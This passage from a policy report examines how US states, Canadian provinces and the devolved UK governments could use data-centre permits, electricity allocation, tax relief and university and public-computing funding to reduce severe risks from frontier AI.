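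Computing power still matters, even though a final training run takes little of it. Developers use far more on experiments, which Epoch AI estimated took up most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. AI agents that speed up research also need chips to run on. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, describes computing power as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, in the same December 2026 post that revealed how little of it most Claude models took to train. If AI is accelerating its own development, as METR found at Anthropic, a shortage of data centres may be one of the few things that slow that development down.

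A pause achieves more when developers are short of powered buildings than when they are short of chips. If chips are the constraint, a developer that loses a site in New York sends the same chips to Texas, and the world's computing power hardly changes. But a developer with nowhere else to install its chips has to leave them unused. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, gave some evidence of a building shortage in late 2025, when he said that the company's problem was no longer a lack of chips but a lack of finished buildings close to power.

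Even so, one state can't cause much delay. Suppose a developer's computing power doubles every year, and a pause in one state removes 10% of the capacity it planned. If the developer can't replace any of that capacity, it reaches each level of computing power about eight weeks late. If it moves half of the lost capacity elsewhere, the delay falls to about four weeks. A delay of that length might matter if evaluators were testing a dangerous model at the time, but nobody times these pauses for that purpose.

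The case for a pause looks stronger if a group of states acts together. If states with half of a developer's planned capacity all paused, and none of that capacity could move, the developer would be set back a full year. Texas and Virginia would have to join, and both have a lot of money at stake. Foreign governments would also have to join, since a developer blocked across the United States could build in the Gulf. Moving there could increase the risk if the new site had weaker protection against theft of the model's weights.

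Pauses also do nothing to make any particular model safer. New York's pause applies equally to a site that would train a frontier model and one that would store bank records. It ends when officials finish a study of power and water, whether or not anyone has learned to control AI agents. Developers could spend the year improving their algorithms and then run them on much more hardware once the pause ends, so progress might jump instead of slowing steadily. A pause designed for safety would end only when a safety condition was met, such as having working outside audits of large developers, and no environmental agency could judge whether it had been met.

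The benefits are uncertain, but the costs are fairly clear. Umatilla expects to lose tax revenue. Ken Pokalsky of the Business Council of New York State warned of "significant adverse economic development impacts" from the legislature's bill. News From The States reports that the head of the state's pipe trades union worried about construction jobs but had no objection to the rest of the bill. A state may reasonably accept those costs for the sake of its grid, but it would be hard to justify them by a reduction in severe risk that the state can't demonstrate.

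### Where blocked projects go

Nobody seems to have recorded what became of a large sample of blocked data centres. Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks local opposition, counted $18 billion of American projects blocked and $46 billion delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. Those totals don't separate projects that companies abandoned from projects that they moved. News reports have the same gap. For example, a $10 billion plan for 423 acres in Delhi Township, Michigan, met immediate opposition from residents and officials and went no further there (Roth, 2026, *Delhi Township no longer being eyed for data center project*). The developer may well have spent the money in another township.

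The individual cases that can be traced suggest that companies often adapt. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a plan to annex the site of a large data centre and supply it with city water. The developer kept the site, which was outside the city, and redesigned the cooling so that it wouldn't need city water. xAI put the servers for its second large Memphis data centre in Tennessee but powered them partly with turbines just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where regulators let it run the turbines temporarily without a permit.

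Singapore is the clearest example of large-scale displacement. Its government stopped approving new data centres from 2019 until early 2022 because they used so much electricity. Over the next few years, the neighbouring Malaysian state of Johor went from about 10 megawatts of data centres to more than 1,000, including those planned or under construction. Johor also had cheap land and power, so the pause doesn't explain all of this growth, but Johor was an obvious alternative for companies that wanted to serve Singapore.

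A restriction can be slow to take effect even where projects don't move elsewhere, as happened in Ireland. In 2021 the national grid operator said it expected to connect no new data centres around Dublin until about 2028. But companies that already had connection contracts kept building and expanding, and data centres' share of the country's electricity use rose from 14% in 2021 to 22% in 2024.

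## What can be asked in return for electricity, tax relief and public land?

Officials can refuse a planning or environmental permit only for reasons connected with the land or the environment. A company has no similar right to scarce power, a tax break or a public site, so a government that provides one can ask in return for commitments that a planning authority couldn't impose. Governments already use these deals to get jobs, local investment and domestic control of data, but they don't appear to have used them to reduce severe AI risk.

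### What the law lets a government ask for

Electricity differs from tax relief and public land because a utility usually has to supply anyone who meets its technical and financial conditions. The Government of B.C.'s *Industrial Electricity Allocation Framework* explains that BC Hydro, which the province owns, has this obligation. The province had to change the rules before BC Hydro could choose between data centres.

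A safety term would need similar legal backing. Without it, a company could argue that the government was using a power for the wrong purpose, the argument that defeated Vancouver's boycott of Shell. According to BetaKit's *Here’s how every Canadian province and territory is governing data centres*, Quebec already faces legal challenges over electricity prices from Google and others. They argue that the province overstepped its authority by directing the energy regulator to consider separate prices for data centres.

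In the UK, the Subsidy Control Act 2022 requires a subsidy to serve a specific policy objective, such as correcting a market failure, and to be proportionate. A safety condition could fit this test quite well, because others would bear most of the harm if a developer let a dangerous model be stolen. Councils in Scotland and Wales must normally get the best price they reasonably can for their land, though they can accept less in return for certain public benefits.

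A US state that sells its own land or power can rely on the Supreme Court's reasoning in *Reeves, Inc. v. Stake* (1980), which let South Dakota favour in-state buyers of cement from its state-owned plant. Tax relief gets less protection. In *New Energy Co. of Indiana v. Limbach* (1988), the court held that Ohio was not acting as a market participant when it gave a tax credit for ethanol. A safety condition on tax relief should still survive if it doesn't favour local developers, but the FRONTIER Act could threaten it because the July text has no savings clause for tax relief.

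### How four provinces ration power

British Columbia makes data centres compete for a fixed amount of electricity. BC Hydro is offering up to 400 megawatts over two years, 300 for AI and 100 for other data centres. Projects of 10 megawatts or more must take part, and bids are capped at 145 megawatts per site. BC Hydro's *Questions and answers for 2026 Call for Demand* (2026) sets a minimum price of 10% above the standard rate. Bidders can improve their chances by offering a higher price, or by agreeing to use less power when the utility needs them to.

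The other criteria include data sovereignty (domestic control of data), environmental benefits and First Nations participation, according to CBC News' *AI, data centre companies will have to compete for electricity in B.C*. Canadian companies generally have an advantage. Applications closed on March 9, 2026, and BC Hydro promised applicants a decision by mid-September, according to the timetable in its *Emerging industries connections*. It doesn't appear to have published a list of winners. Winners must still go through the ordinary connection process, which may show that the local grid can't supply them. BC Hydro expects its next call in early 2028.

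In Quebec, a data centre needs a minister's authorisation for 5 megawatts or more of power. Under a 2026 regulation, the utility's promises to the same customer, for the same site and use, count together over four years, so a company can't avoid authorisation by making several small requests (RRI Canada's *Tightening Oversight of Power Distribution* (2026)). According to the law firm BLG (2026), the criteria emphasise responsible use, strategic priorities, and environmental and social effects.

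Data centres compete with factories for this power. Electricity Forum's *Quebec authorizes nearly 1,000 megawatts of electricity for 11 industrial projects* reports that five of the winners in an earlier round were in the battery sector and one was a data centre. Hydro-Québec, the provincial utility, has also proposed raising the price for new large data centres to an average of 13 cents per kilowatt-hour, about double what other large customers pay. Challenges to that rate were still under way in September.

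Alberta leaves the decision to the Alberta Electric System Operator (AESO), an independent body that runs the grid. AESO set an interim limit of 1,200 megawatts for large new connections, and its *Large Load Projects* shows that two projects took all of it, one with 970 megawatts and the other with 230. By July 30, 2026, companies had asked for about 19,565 megawatts, more than the province's record demand of about 12,800.

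Alberta's next set of rules covers data centres of 75 megawatts or more. Projects with their own dedicated power plants go first, and others can share 1,600 megawatts of grid power for up to three years while they arrange a plant (Slipp, Goyal and colleagues, *Connecting Data Centres to the Grid*, 2026). The AESO was still working out the details in September. No minister can order a connection, according to the Government of Alberta's *Is Alberta's grid ready?*, but a 2025 law lets a minister make regulations about data centres (AESO, *Phase 2A*, 2026). Those regulations would be the obvious place to try a safety term.

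Ontario published its final rules for data centres on November 30, 2026. They cover projects above 50 megawatts whose owners applied on or after June 3, 2025, and the energy minister, Stephen Lecce, is expected to get the power to approve connections conditionally (Freeman, *Ontario moving ahead with plan to charge AI data centres more*, 2026). The province doesn't appear to have set a total limit. BLG's *Data centre regulation in Ontario* (2026) cites a ministry estimate that proposals could exceed 10,000 megawatts.

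Ontario's criteria cover the economy, digital sovereignty and local communities. The Pembina Institute's *Ontario data centre framework points Canadian policy in a constructive direction* welcomes environmental performance as another important factor. Under the August draft, data centres should also advance the province's "security and cybersecurity objectives" and protect people's information. This is the closest any of the four provinces comes to AI safety. A minister could read it to include protecting a model's weights from theft, but the draft was mainly about Canadian data and critical systems.

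The federal government doesn't fill the gap. Its non-binding data centre principles, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and 20 other organisations support, cover local benefits, electricity costs, the environment, transparency about impacts and strategic value to Canada.

### Tax exemptions in US states

More than 30 US states exempt data centre equipment from sales tax. If the tax rate is 6%, a company that buys $1 billion of servers saves $60 million, and it saves again each time it replaces them, which happens every few years.

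States usually ask for investment and jobs in return. Virginia's tax exemption, which saved companies $928 million in the 2023 fiscal year, has required at least $150 million in investment and, in most places, 50 jobs that pay one and a half times the local average wage. Texas has asked for at least $200 million in investment and 20 jobs. Neither state's conditions cover the models that a company trains.

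Illinois sets conditions that are not only economic. Under its 2019 programme, a data centre must become carbon neutral or earn a certificate under a recognised green building standard. An outside body assesses the building for the certificate, so the state doesn't have to inspect it. A state could ask for an independent security certificate in the same way, provided someone offers one that is strict enough for a frontier model.

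Maine has chosen to offer less. Governor Janet Mills vetoed the moratorium in April 2026, but she also signed a law that bars data centres from the state's business development tax incentives, according to Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Rejects First-in-Nation Bill Pausing Data Centers* (2026). The law is a reasonable way to protect public money, especially if companies would have built anyway. But it sets no safety conditions, and Maine can't offer those incentives in exchange for safety commitments.

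### AI Growth Zones in Lanarkshire and Wales

In AI Growth Zones, the UK government promises to help data centres get power and planning approval quickly. It launched the programme in January 2025, named zones in North Wales and South Wales that November, and added Lanarkshire in January 2026. The Scottish Government's *Scotland's Artificial Intelligence strategy 2026-2031* refers to Lanarkshire's selection.

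The UK government sets the criteria for the zones and chooses them. It asked applicants for sites that could have at least 500 megawatts of power by 2030, and it considered land, planning and local benefits. None of the published criteria appears to concern the safety of AI models. The UK government also controls the most valuable benefits. In November 2025 it proposed an electricity discount of up to £24 per megawatt-hour for zones in Scotland, starting in 2027. At the full rate, a data centre that used 100 megawatts continuously would save about £21 million a year.

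Scottish and Welsh ministers control planning policy, business rates, their own grants and some public land. They can attach terms to those benefits. They can also ask the UK government to add a safety term to the zone itself, but they can't change the zone's terms on their own.

The Lanarkshire project's backers offered a community fund worth up to £543 million over 15 years, which shows how much companies will promise for a package like this. The Gloucestershire wind turbine case showed that a planning authority couldn't lawfully count a general payment like that in favour of an application. The choice of partner also matters. The Lanarkshire partners are DataVita, which runs data centres, and CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, so the companies most likely to train a frontier model there would be their customers.

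### Safety terms and who could meet them

A developer that owns its data centre can promise a good deal about the models inside, as Meta could for the campus it is building in Sturgeon County, Alberta. A cloud company knows who rents its chips but may not know what its customers are computing. The owner of a colocation data centre leases server space to several businesses and may never touch their machines.

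| Possible term | Developer with its own site | Cloud company | Owner that leases space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard the building and vet staff | Can do it | Can do it | Can do it |
| Protect model weights from hackers | Can do it | Shares the work with its customer | Can only require it in the lease |
| Report who trains large models | Knows | Knows the customer and the number of chips | Knows the tenant, but perhaps not the tenant's customers |
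| Let evaluators test a model | Can agree | Needs the customer's consent | Needs the tenant's consent, and perhaps that of the tenant's customer |

#### Security

Protecting model weights is probably the easiest term to justify, because part of the work takes place at the site. RAND, an American research organisation, published a guide in 2024 that sets out five levels of security for weights, the highest meant to withstand attacks by the most capable states. An agreement could name a level and require an outside assessment every year. The owner of a leased building would be responsible for doors, cameras and staff, and would have to write the cyber security duties into its leases so that a tenant who ignored them would be in breach.

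A thief needs only one copy of a model, so strict security in Lanarkshire achieves little if the same weights are stored on poorly protected servers in another country. A security requirement would help most at a site where a developer trains a model that it hasn't yet copied elsewhere.

#### Disclosure

A government could require the operator to name every customer that uses more than 5 megawatts, and require those customers to report any training run above 10^26 operations. With the GB200 chips described earlier, a 5-megawatt customer would need about 16 months to complete a run of that size. The threshold would therefore cover any customer that could finish one sooner on one site with those chips, but not a company that hosts a few websites.

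A government may not know which company it is dealing with. The Logic describes anonymous purchases totalling 760 acres, including one by Balloonist, LLC, which it links to Meta. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives wants the public to know who owns a data centre and what it is for before it is approved. That would be a good start, but an owner could give the purpose as "AI computing" without revealing whether anyone trains frontier models there.

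Officials could use electricity data to partly check what companies report. Ontario's grid operator plans to ask large computing sites for technical data about their electricity use. Thousands of chips that train one model tend to pause and restart together, and Meta reported in 2024 that this could make a site's power use jump by tens of megawatts. Such a pattern would be a reason to ask questions but not proof, and developers can smooth it out with batteries or meaningless calculations.

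To make a training run safer, a province would need to pass what it learns about the run to people who can use the information, such as a national AI safety institute. The agreement should say in advance that the province may share it.

#### Access for evaluators

Evaluators can usually test a model over the internet, so they don't need to enter the data centre. They do need the developer to give them access, ideally before release and with some of the model's usual safeguards turned off. A landlord can't grant that access, so a government could get it only by making the developer sign the agreement too. This is realistic when one developer takes the whole site, but much less so when fifty tenants share it.

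The government should ask for permission to run tests on the software rather than for a copy of it. The United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement, in force since 2020, restricts demands for source code as a condition of selling or using software. A company would also resist handing over its code and weights much more than it would resist letting an evaluator in.

A data centre operator that knows nothing about its tenants' models could still give evaluators computing time. Ontario's draft rules treated data centres favourably if they provided computing to small local businesses, so the idea is close to what the province already wants.

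#### Keeping the promise after the power is on

A government cannot enforce a safety term if it loses all its influence once the building opens. Orbit Policy's *A Quick Look at Ontario's Data Centre Playbook* criticised the August draft for saying little about enforcement. British Columbia holds a financial guarantee from successful bidders, but BC Hydro returns it when the site gets power, which is before most safety duties would begin.

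New York's public power authority is a better model. It sells cheap electricity to companies that promise jobs, and it can reduce a company's share of the power if the company doesn't create them. A government could similarly charge a higher rate, or reclaim tax relief, when an operator misses a security audit. These penalties are more believable than a threat to disconnect a site that also hosts a hospital's records.

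Cutting a data centre's power wouldn't reliably stop a dangerous model. Alberta will be able to do this, because its rules make large data centres the first customers to lose electricity in a shortage. But the developer could run the same model elsewhere, and the rules also favour sites with their own power plants, which may not depend on the grid.

### Would companies go somewhere else?

The usual objection to any of these terms is that a company will invest somewhere that doesn't impose them. Governments talk as if this were true. Ontario's economic development minister, Vic Fedeli, said that national and subnational governments are "fiercely competing" for investment. Alberta wants to be the most attractive place in North America to build AI data centres and offers a "concierge service" to guide companies through its approvals. Mondaq's *Six reasons why Canada is emerging as a serious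 data centre jurisdiction* presents the differences between provinces as an advantage for investors, who can choose the approach that suits them.

If Ontario demanded tests of unreleased models and Alberta didn't, a developer could choose Alberta. US sales tax exemptions can create the same competition. When dozens of states offer the same relief, a state that adds an expensive condition looks less attractive than its neighbours, and dropping a condition may attract a project.

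Governments can bargain harder, however, when electricity is scarce. Companies asked Alberta for about 16 times as much electricity as its interim limit allowed. The Narwhal reports that Lecce told data centre companies Ontario now has "the right to say no". Manitoba's cabinet has already vetoed one very large project, and Saskatchewan insists on Canadian ownership, which excludes most of the biggest American companies. These governments are evidently willing to lose some investors.

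The length of the queue for electricity connections overstates governments' bargaining power, because some of the proposed projects will never be built. BLG warns that outsiders may apply for a connection at someone else's site to demand concessions for withdrawing. A company that brings its own power plant also needs less from the government.

Prices are a better guide to what companies might accept. At Quebec's proposed rate, a data centre that used 100 megawatts all year would pay about C$114 million for electricity, roughly C$57 million more than at the usual rate for large customers. An annual security audit or a list of large tenants would cost far less than that difference, so a company willing to pay the higher rate is unlikely to leave over the audit. But cheap electricity doesn't compensate a developer for giving access to unreleased models, because the developer's main worries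 would be delay and loss of secrecy.

A government would also have to give up something else it wants to get a safety term. Premiers want jobs, lower bills and local ownership, and a company that has agreed to all of these has less reason to agree to more. The UK government has an easier choice with its growth zones because it could put the same security and disclosure terms into every zone. Lanarkshire and North Wales would then have no reason to compete by dropping them, although a company could still build in another country.

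## What can funding terms for universities and public computing achieve?

A province can set funding conditions for a public university that a frontier developer would refuse. The university needs the province's money for buildings, salaries and student places, and it can't move elsewhere as a data centre company can. These conditions do little to change how developers behave, because universities don't train frontier models. They are more useful for making risky academic research safer, mainly in biology, and for paying people to test frontier models independently.

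### Who pays for what

US states and Canadian provinces mostly fund universities as institutions, while national governments provide most of the research grants that academics compete for. California's 2026–27 budget gives the University of California (UC) and California State University more than $5 billion each, according to CalMatters' *Newsom's final budget sends more than a billion dollars*. UC also received $3 billion in federal research grants in 2024–25, nearly half of its research funding. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, proposed a $12 billion bond for science grants, which would have given California a large research budget to attach terms to. The bond passed the Senate but stalled in the Assembly.

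Canada divides the work similarly, although Quebec also has sizeable research funds. The Scottish Funding Council gives Scotland's universities roughly £1.1 billion a year, including research money based on the quality of past work. Medr does the same job in Wales. UK Research and Innovation, which covers the whole UK, runs most competitions for research project grants and funds doctoral training centres in AI.

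The UK government also pays for the country's main AI research computers. *Placing the Control Plane* (2026), a paper by researchers who used Isambard-AI in Bristol and Zenith in Cambridge, lists the government's science department, DSIT, as a funder of both machines. Scottish and Welsh ministers can't set the terms for using them.

### How funders attach conditions

Some governments sign an agreement with each university about what the university should achieve. Ontario ties part of its funding to results such as graduates' employment and research income. Scotland used "outcome agreements" until 2024 and now has a similar framework. Neither government appears to measure anything related to severe AI risk.

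A legislature can also write conditions into its budget. California's budget includes instructions to UC, even though the state constitution gives UC unusual independence. The UCLA Faculty Association's *Details Details* (2025) reproduces these instructions and suggests that some people might call them "micromanagement".

Such conditions are a weak threat when they apply to a university's main grant. Staff pay takes up about 75% of the University of California's spending, according to the California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026). If the state cut that grant because of a careless laboratory, it would mostly hurt people who have nothing to do with AI.

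A government can more easily withhold money for a new building, a project grant or time on a shared computer. Empire AI, New York's public computing project, already does this on a small scale. According to its *Project reports and highlights* page, researchers must submit a one-page public report for non-experts before they can get more computing time.

### What existing research security rules cover

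The closest precedents are rules meant to stop foreign governments from stealing or influencing research. A 2021 Florida law requires the state's larger research institutions to screen foreign applicants for research jobs, and in 2023 the state restricted universities' partnerships with China and six other countries. Texas set up a council on research security in 2025.

In 2021, Alberta's government told its four main research universities to pause new partnerships with organisations linked to the Chinese government. Ontario makes applicants for some provincial research funds complete a checklist on economic and geopolitical risk, and a 2025 law requires the province's public colleges and universities to have research security plans.

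These rules restrict who might obtain the research but don't address what it could do, so a university could satisfy all of them while a trustworthy team published a dangerous model. But they show that a state or province can make every university follow a security procedure. Ontario could, without creating a new system, ask for plans that cover model weights and hazardous biological data.

Two Chinese graduate students and a professor sued over Florida's 2023 restrictions, which they said discriminated based on national origin. AI research depends heavily on foreign students, so a rule based on nationality could drive away the people a safety programme needs. A rule about how laboratories store dangerous files would avoid that problem.

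### Terms aimed at severe risk

Florida has the strongest subnational rule on dual-use research, which is work that could help or harm people, such as a study of what makes a virus spread. Since 2023 it has banned research that is reasonably likely to create an "enhanced potential pandemic pathogen", a germ that researchers have made more dangerous. Applicants for state or local research money must disclose whether their project falls under the ban, and funders may not knowingly approve it if it does.

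Florida's funding condition is about mass casualties, though the state's legislators were reacting to Covid-19, not AI. The condition probably doesn't cover a computer scientist who trains a model on virus genomes, because training a model doesn't create a germ.

Such models deserve attention even though they are tiny by frontier standards. In February 2025 the Arc Institute, a Californian non-profit that works with Stanford and two UC campuses, released Evo 2, a model that can write DNA sequences. Its developers excluded viruses that infect people, animals and plants from the training data, but other researchers later restored some of the missing ability by training the model further on viruses that infect humans. Evo 2 took about 2 × 10^24 operations to train, a fiftieth of SB 53's threshold, so the state laws on frontier developers wouldn't cover a university that built a similar model.

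A funder could require a university to review such a project before training starts and again before anyone releases the weights. Many research universities already have committees that review dangerous experiments under federal rules, so this would cost little. No state, province or devolved funder appears to require such reviews for AI models.

A rule on protecting model weights would affect few academics today, because most of them use models that anyone can download, and guarding a copy of a public file is pointless. The rule would matter when researchers modify a model. For example, a team might remove a model's safeguards to test how much it could help a terrorist, and terrorists would want the modified version. Laboratory data that links particular mutations to how easily a virus spreads would need protection for the same reason. A funder could require researchers to keep these files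 on isolated machines, record who opens them and delete them when the project ends.

No subnational funder seems to have adopted that rule either. Empire AI's terms of use come closest. They require all users to live in the United States, limit them to approved project activities, and prohibit remote access from a list of restricted countries to comply with export controls and other laws.

Funders could also require researchers to publish safety evaluations of any large model they train or modify with public money. None appears to do so, but Empire AI could add a question about dangerous capabilities to its one-page report. The funder would need to exempt hazardous details. For example, researchers can disclose that a model helped with a difficult step in growing a virus without publishing the step.

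The simplest funding term reserves money for safety research. New York comes closest to doing this. The State University of New York is putting $25 million of capital into a Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton, alongside a $30 million private gift, according to the governor's office (*Governor Hochul Announces Empire AI Beta Fully Online*, 2026). But "responsibility" could cover anything from biased hiring software to loss of control, and the announcement doesn't reserve any of the money for severe risk.

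### CalCompute: a public computer without a budget

Marketplace's *California explores possibility of public GPU infrastructure* (2025) reports that only a handful of companies can now afford to build and study the most advanced models. California's SB 53 tried to address this with plans for CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would sit within the University of California if possible. A group of 14 academics, technical experts, union representatives and public interest advocates would design it and propose who could use it, in a report due by January 1, 2027.

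However, the section of the law that creates CalCompute takes effect only when the legislature funds it, according to the text published by CounselStack. The legislature doesn't appear to have done so. The California Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 4 Agenda* (2026) lists five items for the agency responsible for CalCompute, none of them about the cluster. The higher education and general government items in the committee's *Budget Act of 2026* highlights don't include it either.

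In spring 2026, nobody had appointed the 14 members, according to the UC CalCompute Coalition, a private group that campaigns for the project. The coalition decided to write its own report. It is using the name CalCompute on its fundraising page, where it asks for about $13,700, mostly to rent computing power.

Meanwhile, California's universities are spending far more on commercial AI. The Santa Barbara Independent's *Why California’s Universities Are Setting Up Their Own AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that California State University has signed contracts with OpenAI worth about $56 million through 2029. The state's community colleges want $21 million next year for a more independent AI network. The network is meant to save money and protect data, so it wouldn't necessarily reduce severe risk.

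### Empire AI: a working computer with little safety research

New York has built computing capacity through Empire AI, a consortium of ten universities and research institutions. The state is contributing up to $340 million in capital, and other public and private money brings the total to more than $500 million, according to the University at Buffalo (2025). The consortium's second machine, Beta, cost $40 million and was fully online by August 2026, with more than 300 projects waiting to use it. A much larger machine, Gamma, should be ready by the end of 2027.

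Other public projects are smaller or serve different users. Massachusetts gave $31 million for a cluster open to businesses as well as academics, according to MassTech, a state agency. California's campuses share their own chips through a network called CENIC AIR. The San Diego supercomputer centre, which helps run the network, describes it as a fairer alternative to expensive commercial services (SDSC, 2026).

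| Project | Money | Capacity | Users and access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empire AI, New York | More than $500 million, up to $340 million of it from the state | 288 Nvidia B200 chips in Beta | Researchers at ten member institutions, for approved projects |
| CalCompute, California | No state money found | None | Undecided |
| CENIC AIR, California | Colleges buy their own equipment | 1,044 chips in March 2026 | More than 20 public campuses |
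| Massachusetts cluster | $31 million state grant | Hundreds of chips | Startups, businesses, researchers and educators |
| Isambard-AI, UK government | About £225 million | 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips | Researchers across the UK, who apply for time |

Beta is large for a university, but nobody will train a frontier model on it. Each of its chips can perform about 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second. If a training run achieved 40% of that speed, the whole machine would take about 12 years to reach SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations. Gamma would still need more than two years. But Beta could train a biological model like Evo 2 in about three months, so its rules should cover such models.

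Little of Empire AI's work seems to concern severe risk. HR&Advisors' *Empire AI Impact Analysis* (2025), a study for a group that supports Empire AI, sorts 139 projects into technology and digital media (52), biotechnology and life sciences (47), and advanced manufacturing and clean technology (40). Safety isn't a category, so these three could include some safety projects. But none of the eight projects featured on Empire AI's research page is about severe harm from AI, and one is a dataset meant partly to make language models more capable.

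The closest project is Kilian Weinberger's at Cornell, which is developing language models that users can control more precisely. Weinberger told HR&A that without Empire AI the team would have had to turn to the private sector, "and then we couldn't publish our work". Public computing can therefore protect academics' independence as well as save them money.

New York could use its capital funding to reserve a share of the computer for safety research. Ten percent of Beta would be about 29 chips, available year-round. Weinberger says training the team's models takes days or weeks on dozens of chips, so the reserved share could support roughly one such project at a time. Researchers could also use it to test downloadable models and study how they work internally. The same share of Gamma would provide several times as much computing power, and the state can still negotiate the terms before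 Gamma opens.

The federal government may soon spread this model. The National Science Foundation has announced $100 million for state and regional AI computing hubs. A state that contributes to a hub could ask for a share of its computing time for safety research before other researchers depend on the machine.

### Mila, Vector and Amii

Canada's three national AI institutes each receive provincial and federal funding. Ontario promised the Vector Institute in Toronto C$50 million when it opened in 2017, and Alberta has supported Amii in Edmonton and its predecessor since 2002. In February 2026, Quebec announced another C$36 million for Mila in Montreal, according to BetaKit's *Québec government invests $36 million to sustain Mila’s AI research*.

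Quebec wants its money to keep Mila among the world's best research institutes and make the province a leader in ethical and responsible AI. Mila's chief executive, Valérie Pisano, also stressed helping businesses and attracting talent. None of the three institutes appears to publish the share of its budget that goes to safety, and no province seems to require a minimum. The clearest earmark for safety is the C$50 million over five years that the federal government promised in 2024 for a Canadian AI Safety Institute, which funds research partly through academics at the three institutes.

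Even so, Mila does important work on severe risk. According to its *Impact Report 2024-2025*, Mila led the launch of LawZero, a non-profit that Mila's founder, Yoshua Bengio, set up to develop safer kinds of AI. Mila also contributed to the first International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence that Bengio chaired. The UK government then hired Mila to deliver the next edition, according to a DSIT contract notice.

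Quebec deserves only part of the credit, because Bengio was famous long before the latest grant and LawZero began with philanthropic money. But decades of public funding helped build a research community in Montreal that the UK government wanted to hire, even though it has its own AI Security Institute. A province can hardly acquire that kind of expertise in an emergency.

### Academic freedom and departing graduates

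A government that pays for research can easily start to control it. Quebec passed a law in 2022 to protect academic freedom in universities, and Scottish law protects it too. Ministers who decided which AI projects were too dangerous could block work that merely embarrassed them or a local employer. Peer reviewers and a university safety committee should make those decisions instead, give their reasons in writing and allow appeals. Rules about how to store dangerous files interfere much less with research than rules about which questions academics may ask.

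If funding terms required academics to publish every evaluation, a developer might refuse to let them test an unreleased model. The funder could allow a short delay while the developer fixed a serious flaw, but it shouldn't let the developer veto publication.

Many of the people a government trains will leave for industry or other countries. Stanford's AI Index found that about 71% of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada went into industry in 2022, while 20% stayed in academia. The Logic quotes a complaint that Quebec's talent "gets harvested by other countries". A graduate who joins a developer's safety team may still reduce severe risk, perhaps more than they would have at home, but the province that paid for the training can no longer get independent advice from them.

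A province could fund students' degrees in AI evaluation on the condition that they then work in government. The US CyberCorps programme does this for cyber security, requiring students to work in government for as long as they held the scholarship. The province would need to have jobs ready and pay enough that graduates didn't leave as soon as their required service ended.

### Evaluators and advisers

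Developers do most of the safety research on the largest models, and academics remain underused, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI*. Developers have the best access to these models, but they also have an interest in the results. They fund some of the outside research too. NYU (2026) announced that its Alignment Research Group had joined Microsoft's network of outside testers and received a $25,000 gift. The gift is small and has no conditions, but a university that relied on many such gifts would find it harder to criticise its donors.

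A state could fund a research group of its own at modest cost. With $2 million a year, a university could employ six researchers at $200,000 each, including benefits, and have $800,000 left for computing. HR&A puts the commercial price of the computing for Weinberger's project at about $22,000 a week, so $800,000 would buy about 36 weeks on that scale. The $2 million is 0.04% of what California gives UC each year.

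Such a group could test released models for cyber abilities, check the claims in suppliers' safety documents and help officials investigate incidents. It could also advise legislators, as academics did in California. In September 2024 Governor Newsom asked three scholars from Stanford, Berkeley and the Carnegie Endowment how to govern frontier AI. Bommasani and colleagues published the final report nine months later, and Wiener drew on its recommendations for SB 53.

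Six people couldn't test every frontier model thoroughly, or inspect the internal work of a developer that refused to cooperate. Developers' terms of use can also discourage outside testing, which is why Bommasani and colleagues recommend legal protection, or "safe harbors", for independent evaluators. A state without such a law could write the same protection into its purchasing contracts, requiring suppliers to let its university evaluators test the models it buys and publish what they find.

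## How can these governments influence national policy and one another?

A government that can't make rules for frontier developers can ask its national government to make them, and it can share draft laws and evidence with governments that can. A national law would bind the developer itself, which few contracts or permits can do. But few of these channels oblige anyone to act. US states have helped defeat one national measure and written much of the text for another. Scotland has mostly received polite replies, Wales has asked for little, and the Canadian provinces have barely tried.

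### What each channel can compel

| Channel | Who can use it | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|
| Letter, resolution or testimony | Any government | Nothing |
| Joint letter from governors or attorneys general | US states | Nothing, though attorneys general can follow it with a lawsuit |
| Model bill | US states and Canadian provinces | Nothing until a legislature passes it |
| Legislative consent motion | Scottish Parliament and Senedd | Nothing in law |
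| Ministerial forum or federal-provincial meeting | Scotland, Wales and the provinces | Nothing unless the national government agrees |
| Agreement with a foreign government | All of them, within limits | Usually nothing, because most are non-binding |

The UK's devolved legislatures can refuse consent to a bill in the UK Parliament, but they can't block it. By convention, the UK Parliament does not normally legislate on devolved matters unless the devolved legislature has passed a legislative consent motion. The Scottish and Welsh devolution statutes now record this convention, but the UK Supreme Court held in *Miller* (2017) that judges can't enforce it. The Scottish Parliament and the Senedd both refused consent to the Internal Market Bill in 2020, and Westminster passed it anyway.

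A UK law on frontier AI developers might not need the consent of devolved legislatures, since most of its content would be reserved to the UK Parliament. Consent would matter if the bill also gave duties to devolved bodies, such as Scottish health boards. Scottish ministers could then bargain over those clauses, for example by asking for a right to receive developers' incident reports in return.

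UK and devolved ministers also meet in a system of committees set up in 2022. The system has a procedure for disputes, but nobody can impose a result on the UK government.

Attorneys general have more power because they can enforce existing law. In 2025 OpenAI, which was controlled by a non-profit, needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to object to its plan to restructure its business. They obtained commitments that a safety committee could halt a model's release and that the company's directors would put its mission ahead of profit in decisions on safety and security. These terms bear more directly on severe risk than any public contract described so far. But the two officials had leverage only because OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware and has its headquarters in California, so the attorney general of another state, such as Montana, could have done little more than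 sign a letter.

Agreements with foreign governments can work when both sides have something to exchange. California and Quebec linked their carbon markets in 2014. The first Trump administration sued, arguing that California had intruded on foreign policy, and lost in a federal trial court in 2020. California and Quebec could try a similar arrangement for AI incident reports, though California would probably have to amend SB 53 first to let Quebec receive them.

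### The fight over the 2025 moratorium

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a tax and spending bill by 215 votes to 214. One clause would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws that regulate AI. In the Senate, Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, rewrote the clause as a condition on federal broadband money, which helped it meet the Senate's rules for budget bills.

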